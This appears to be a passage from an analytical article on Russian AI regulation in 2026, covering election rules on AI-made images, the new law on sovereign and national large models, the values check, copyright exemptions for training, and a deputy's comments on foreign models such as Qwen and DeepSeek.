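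Public figures may need both kinds of protection. Меркель (2026) reports in *Поймали в нейросети* that about 900 unique deepfakes had been found in Russia by September 2026, ten times as many as two and a half years earlier, and that recent prominent cases involved the heads of regions. The data come from VisionLabs, a face-recognition company. Such a count would probably not include a cloned voice used in one private phone call.

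### AI in election campaigns

Russia restricted AI-made images of people in campaign material before the September 2026 election. The Duma's legislation committee approved the restriction with an exception for candidates, according to Profile's *Комитет Думы одобрил запрет на ИИ-образы людей в предвыборной агитации*. The Duma passed the law in April, and the president signed it on 2 May, according to www1.ru's *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* (2026).

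Profile and www1.ru describe the measure as a ban, but Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigners may use an AI-made image or voice of an adult Russian citizen who has agreed in writing, and that parties may use those of their own candidates. New People could therefore have used an AI-made image of Tkachev in its campaign videos, but not one of a rival who had refused.

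Tkachev has made no confirmed comment on these rules. In late August, Ведомости's *Почему нейросети не будут массово использовать в агитации накануне выборов* (2026) suggested that AI would not be widely used in campaigning but had become a tool against opponents. A consent rule works on parties that sign their advertisements, but fakes that no campaign admits to making are a harder problem because the authorities still have to find out who made them.

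## The 2026 AI law, foreign AI services and Russian models

Tkachev has spoken in more detail about the 2026 AI law than about election rules, and mostly with approval. On 11 July 2026 he called Russia's approach a "balancing position" that lets the country use the best foreign work while keeping its own data secure, according to Мамров's *Депутат: закон об ИИ в России позволяет сохранять баланс в развитии технологий* (2026). The law was much narrower than the digital ministry's first proposal.

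### From a law on all AI to a law on large models

The ministry published its draft on 18 March. As KKMP summarised it, the draft set duties for everyone from model developers to ordinary users. Anyone who let a system make decisions about people's rights without human involvement would have had to tell those people. In cases chosen by the government, people could have refused to deal with AI. State information systems could have used only "trusted" models from an official register, and the authorities could have banned or restricted cross-border AI technology.

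Most of this was gone by June. A presidential council on civil legislation had objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Large companies and business associations had also complained. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) describes a 13-article text whose focus had shifted from controlling the market to supporting major Russian developers.

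The text changed again between the first reading on 7 July and the final votes the next day. РАПСИ's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) reports that only companies and sole traders, not private individuals, now count as model developers. Deputies rejected an amendment that would have given small and medium-sized businesses an easier route to national status. The Federation Council approved the law on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026), and the president signed it nine days later.

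The law covers large foundational models, which perform many different intellectual tasks at roughly human level or above, serve as a basis for other software, and have at least one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, YandexGPT and GigaChat as examples. A website's recommendation system would normally fall outside the law.

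The 2026 AI law leaves much of the detail to the government and introduces no new penalties. The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, but the rules on sovereign and national models do not start until 1 March 2027, according to the law firm SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). No model officially has either status yet.

### Where the line between sovereign and national runs

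Both kinds of model must come from a Russian company in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality controls more than half of the votes. They must process requests and store data in data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies. They must also pass an official check that they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

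They differ in what may go into them:

- The developer of a **sovereign model** must carry out the development itself at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. Denuo adds that this extends to the initial coefficients, the numbers from which training starts.
- A **national model** may contain foreign components, including another large model, if they come with an open licence. Its essential characteristics, such as its structure, software and adjustable parameters, must still be determined and modified by the Russian developer. The government will decide the exact list of characteristics, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

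Tkachev described a sovereign model as one made in Russia entirely from Russian components, and a national model as one that has absorbed the experience of countries that succeeded in particular parts of the technology. His summary is fair but omits the licence. A Russian company can't build a national model on the models behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not release them. The criteria that Pepeliaev Group lists do not include the origin of the hardware, although "Russian components" might suggest Russian chips.

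Suppose a company in Moscow meets the conditions on ownership, data centres and values, and wants to offer a chatbot based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models (the numbers set during training), so anyone can download them and run the models on their own servers.

| What the company does | Sovereign? | National? |
|---|---|---|
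| Runs Qwen unchanged on a server in Moscow | No | Probably not |
| Trains Qwen further on Russian material | No | Probably |
| Borrows ideas from Qwen's design but trains its own model from scratch | Probably, if it can reproduce the training | Probably |

Moving an unchanged copy of Qwen to Moscow doesn't make it a sovereign model, because Alibaba did the original training and the company hosting the copy cannot repeat it. The copy is probably not a national model either, because the company has chosen where it runs but hasn't determined or modified anything essential about it.

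Further training changes the weights, but it usually leaves the structure as Alibaba designed it. A Russian developer has to determine the structure, so on a strict reading the company would fail again. The government is unlikely to read the law this way, because the permission to build on other large models would then be nearly useless. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, started from Qwen, but according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026), an industry source told the business outlet RBC in June that Yandex's model qualified as national.

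It is still unclear how much the company would have to change. If the government's list is lax, a Chinese model could qualify as a Russian national one after a few hours of extra training.

### Foreign models, Russian data

Tkachev's argument about data is sound. A model's weights are a file, so a company can run them on its own server without sending users' questions to Alibaba. He stressed that a national model must have its own servers to process Russia's data, and the law requires data centres in Russia.

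However, local servers protect only the data. A model can carry its maker's political slant or a hidden security flaw wherever it runs, and Russia would still depend on foreigners to make the original model. This dependence is already considerable. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) cites tests by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, which concluded that the models of Yandex, T-Bank, the phone operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries were all built on Qwen. Yandex's documentation confirms that the company started from Qwen's weights, and says this made a full training cycle about ten times shorter than starting from random ones.

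The exception was GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber. Its developers acknowledged taking inspiration from the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, and it failed some fairly basic tasks in the newspaper's tests.

These findings make "balancing" a less convincing description, since most of the Russian models tested are built on one Chinese family. But they also strengthen Tkachev's case for a national class. If the law recognised only sovereign models, a state agency that had to use a Russian model might be limited to GigaChat. Depending on open weights is also fairly safe. If Alibaba stopped publishing them, the Moscow company would fall behind but could keep running the version it had, whereas a foreign online service can cut off its Russian users overnight.

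Sovereign models also depend on imported chips, and without enough of them a company that owns all its code could still be unable to train a better model. bne IntelliNews reports that unofficial imports of AI servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and that Russia's own Baikal AI chips are not expected until about 2029 or 2030.

Tkachev expects the government to provide financial support, at least by combining existing benefits for IT companies, such as relief on VAT, profit tax and social contributions. The law leaves the choice of support measures to the government.

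### Who will use each kind of model?

Soon after the president signed the law, Tkachev predicted that national models would be open to all citizens, with some protection but no serious restrictions. He said sovereign models would probably serve closed parts of the economy and the security agencies. Their security would be "at the highest level", he said, because Russia would have developed all their components and software. These comments appeared in *В Госдуме считают лишним регулирование применения ИИ в корпоративных делах*, a report by the Moskva city news agency.

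The law does not divide users in this way, but lets the government name cases in which only sovereign models, only national models, or only models of either kind may be used. The explanatory note gives state information systems as an example of a sensitive area, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The government needs the central bank's agreement to name such cases in banking and finance. Unless the government decides otherwise, a ministry could use a national model built on Qwen. The public can already use GigaChat, which RBC's source considered sovereign.

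The claim about security is also doubtful. Developers of sovereign and national models have the same legal duties to take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. Separate laws or presidential decrees may add stricter rules for defence and state security, and Tkachev may have been thinking of those. A badly configured Russian model could still leak documents.

### Has Russia banned foreign chatbots?

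The law contains no general ban on foreign AI. Yevgeny Revenko, deputy head of the United Russia faction, told a youth forum on 29 July 2026 that the law "bans nothing" and that Russia wanted digital sovereignty, not digital isolation. РИА Новости reported his remarks in *Закон об ИИ не запрещает использование зарубежных платформ, заявил депутат* (2026). The unnamed deputy in that headline is Revenko, not Tkachev.

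Revenko is right about the current text, but the government can create bans under it. Once the government reserves a use for Russian models, nobody may use ChatGPT for that purpose. Information systems that already use a large model on 1 March 2027 may keep it until 1 September 2032, but only if they process and store the data in Russia. This transition period could cover a copy of Qwen on a Moscow server, but not a connection to ChatGPT's servers abroad.

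Companies outside the reserved areas must still follow the law on personal data. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that processing personal data with a foreign AI service may count as a cross-border transfer, which a company must report to Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. They recommend keeping personal data out of AI systems altogether.

Tkachev's confirmed comments on foreign AI date from the summer of 2026. In them he treats foreign models as useful material for Russian developers and does not call for a ban on foreign services. It is unclear what he said about ChatGPT after its release in November 2022, or whether he recommended Russian alternatives then.

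### The values check and the government's powers

The law includes a values check, and the government will set the procedure for it. Linux.org.ru's *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации»* (2026) calls it unusual to require proof that a model's weights, which are a set of numbers, are consistent with spiritual and moral values. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko defended the requirement by saying it was important to give Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax.

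An official could ask a model questions about patriotism or the family and grade its answers. But users will phrase their questions in many other ways, and the model may answer those differently, so a light check would prove little. A strict check might push developers to make their models avoid accurate but unwelcome answers, for example about Soviet repression.

The check applies only to models that seek sovereign or national status. The Moscow company could skip it and still sell its chatbot, but it would lose access to state support, the reserved uses and free training material (explained below). A small company may be able to accept that loss, but a company that wants government customers has little choice but to go through the check. There is no confirmed comment by Tkachev on the check.

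Natalya Kasperskaya, head of the data-security group InfoWatch, criticised almost everything else about the bill. bne IntelliNews quotes her as saying that it gave the government too much authority, ignored security and left citizens almost unprotected. She also expected it to entrench Sber and Yandex as a duopoly.

Her complaint about citizens' rights is well founded, because the March draft contained several of the rights she said were missing, including the right to refuse AI in some cases. The monopoly claim is harder to judge before the government sets the rules, but the Duma's refusal to make things easier for smaller businesses gives it some support.

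Tkachev is content to leave much of the detail to decrees, which the government can change more quickly than laws and without a vote in the Duma. It could use them to make the national class generous or nearly worthless.

### Copyright and the "trap"

The "trap" Tkachev described to Mamrov was that clear copyright rules would bind only Russian developers and make Russia a "donor" of information to foreign ones. But the law the Duma had passed three days before that interview already had a rule on training that favours Russian developers. Under Article 10, training a sovereign or national model on a protected work does not infringe copyright if the developer has a lawfully obtained copy, or if the work is publicly available and no technical barrier restricts access to it.

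If a novelist publishes a novel free on her website, Sber could use it from March 2027 to train a sovereign model without asking her. If she sold it as an e-book instead, Sber could not break the copy protection, but it could use a lawfully obtained copy. Denuo notes that the law does not regulate payment and assumes that such use will be free.

Sber and Yandex have little reason to fear Tkachev's trap if their models get the status. Russian developers outside the two classes, such as a company with a foreign majority owner, have more reason to worry. According to Linux.org.ru, they would have to use openly licensed material or sign contracts with rights holders. The exemption doesn't cover foreign developers either, but rights holders would struggle to enforce their rights against them. A small, law-abiding company in Russia could therefore end up worse off than both Sber and OpenAI.

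The "donor" part of the argument is weaker, because foreign developers can copy the novelist's website whatever rules Russia sets for Sber. Letting Sber use the novel too makes the competition more even, but neither side pays the novelist. Nechaev's proposal that developers should pay authors would help her, but it would also add a cost for Russian companies that foreign ones might avoid, which is what Tkachev fears.

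The exemption also has practical problems. It covers training a sovereign or national model, but a model can pass the values check only after it has been trained. If the model failed, the novelist could argue that the developer never had the right to use her book. The law also permits only short-term copying into computer memory, but developers often keep their training collections for months.

The law requires providers to tell users who holds the rights to AI-generated material, but it does not settle authorship. РАПСИ reports that the Duma rejected a New People amendment under which civil law would have determined authorship. The proposal fits Tkachev's remark that copyright belongs in the Civil Code, although it is unconfirmed whether he helped write the amendment.

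### The manager who used DeepSeek

Tkachev does not think every problem involving AI needs an AI law. A Moscow engineering company dismissed a senior manager for disclosing trade secrets. According to the company, she had blind-copied her private address when forwarding work documents and uploaded files from a protected internal system to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. A Moscow court refused to reinstate her or change the recorded grounds for her dismissal.

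Tkachev told the Moskva agency that this was a matter of "corporate hygiene" in handling confidential documents. In his view, sending the files over a social network would have raised the same problem. He saw no need for a separate law on how companies use AI.

The outcome supports Tkachev, because the company dismissed the manager and the court upheld the decision without relying on any rule specific to AI. Her blind copies would have been a problem even without DeepSeek. The company could reduce the risk in future by running DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers, so that staff could use the model without sending files to China. Tkachev also sensibly warned against sending secret or restricted documents even to a sovereign model.

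But a leak is an easy case for existing law. If the same company used a model to decide whom to dismiss, there might be no leak, and the employees' main concern would be how the model had assessed them. The March draft would have entitled them to know that a machine had made the decision. Now they would have to rely on general labour and personal-data law, which may be enough, though the DeepSeek case doesn't show that it is.

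New People has itself wanted an AI-specific rule in this area. In November 2024, Nechaev and a first deputy chair proposed that written consent to personal data processing should state that AI would be used, according to www1.ru's *AI in law* (2024). It is unconfirmed whether this deputy chair was Tkachev.
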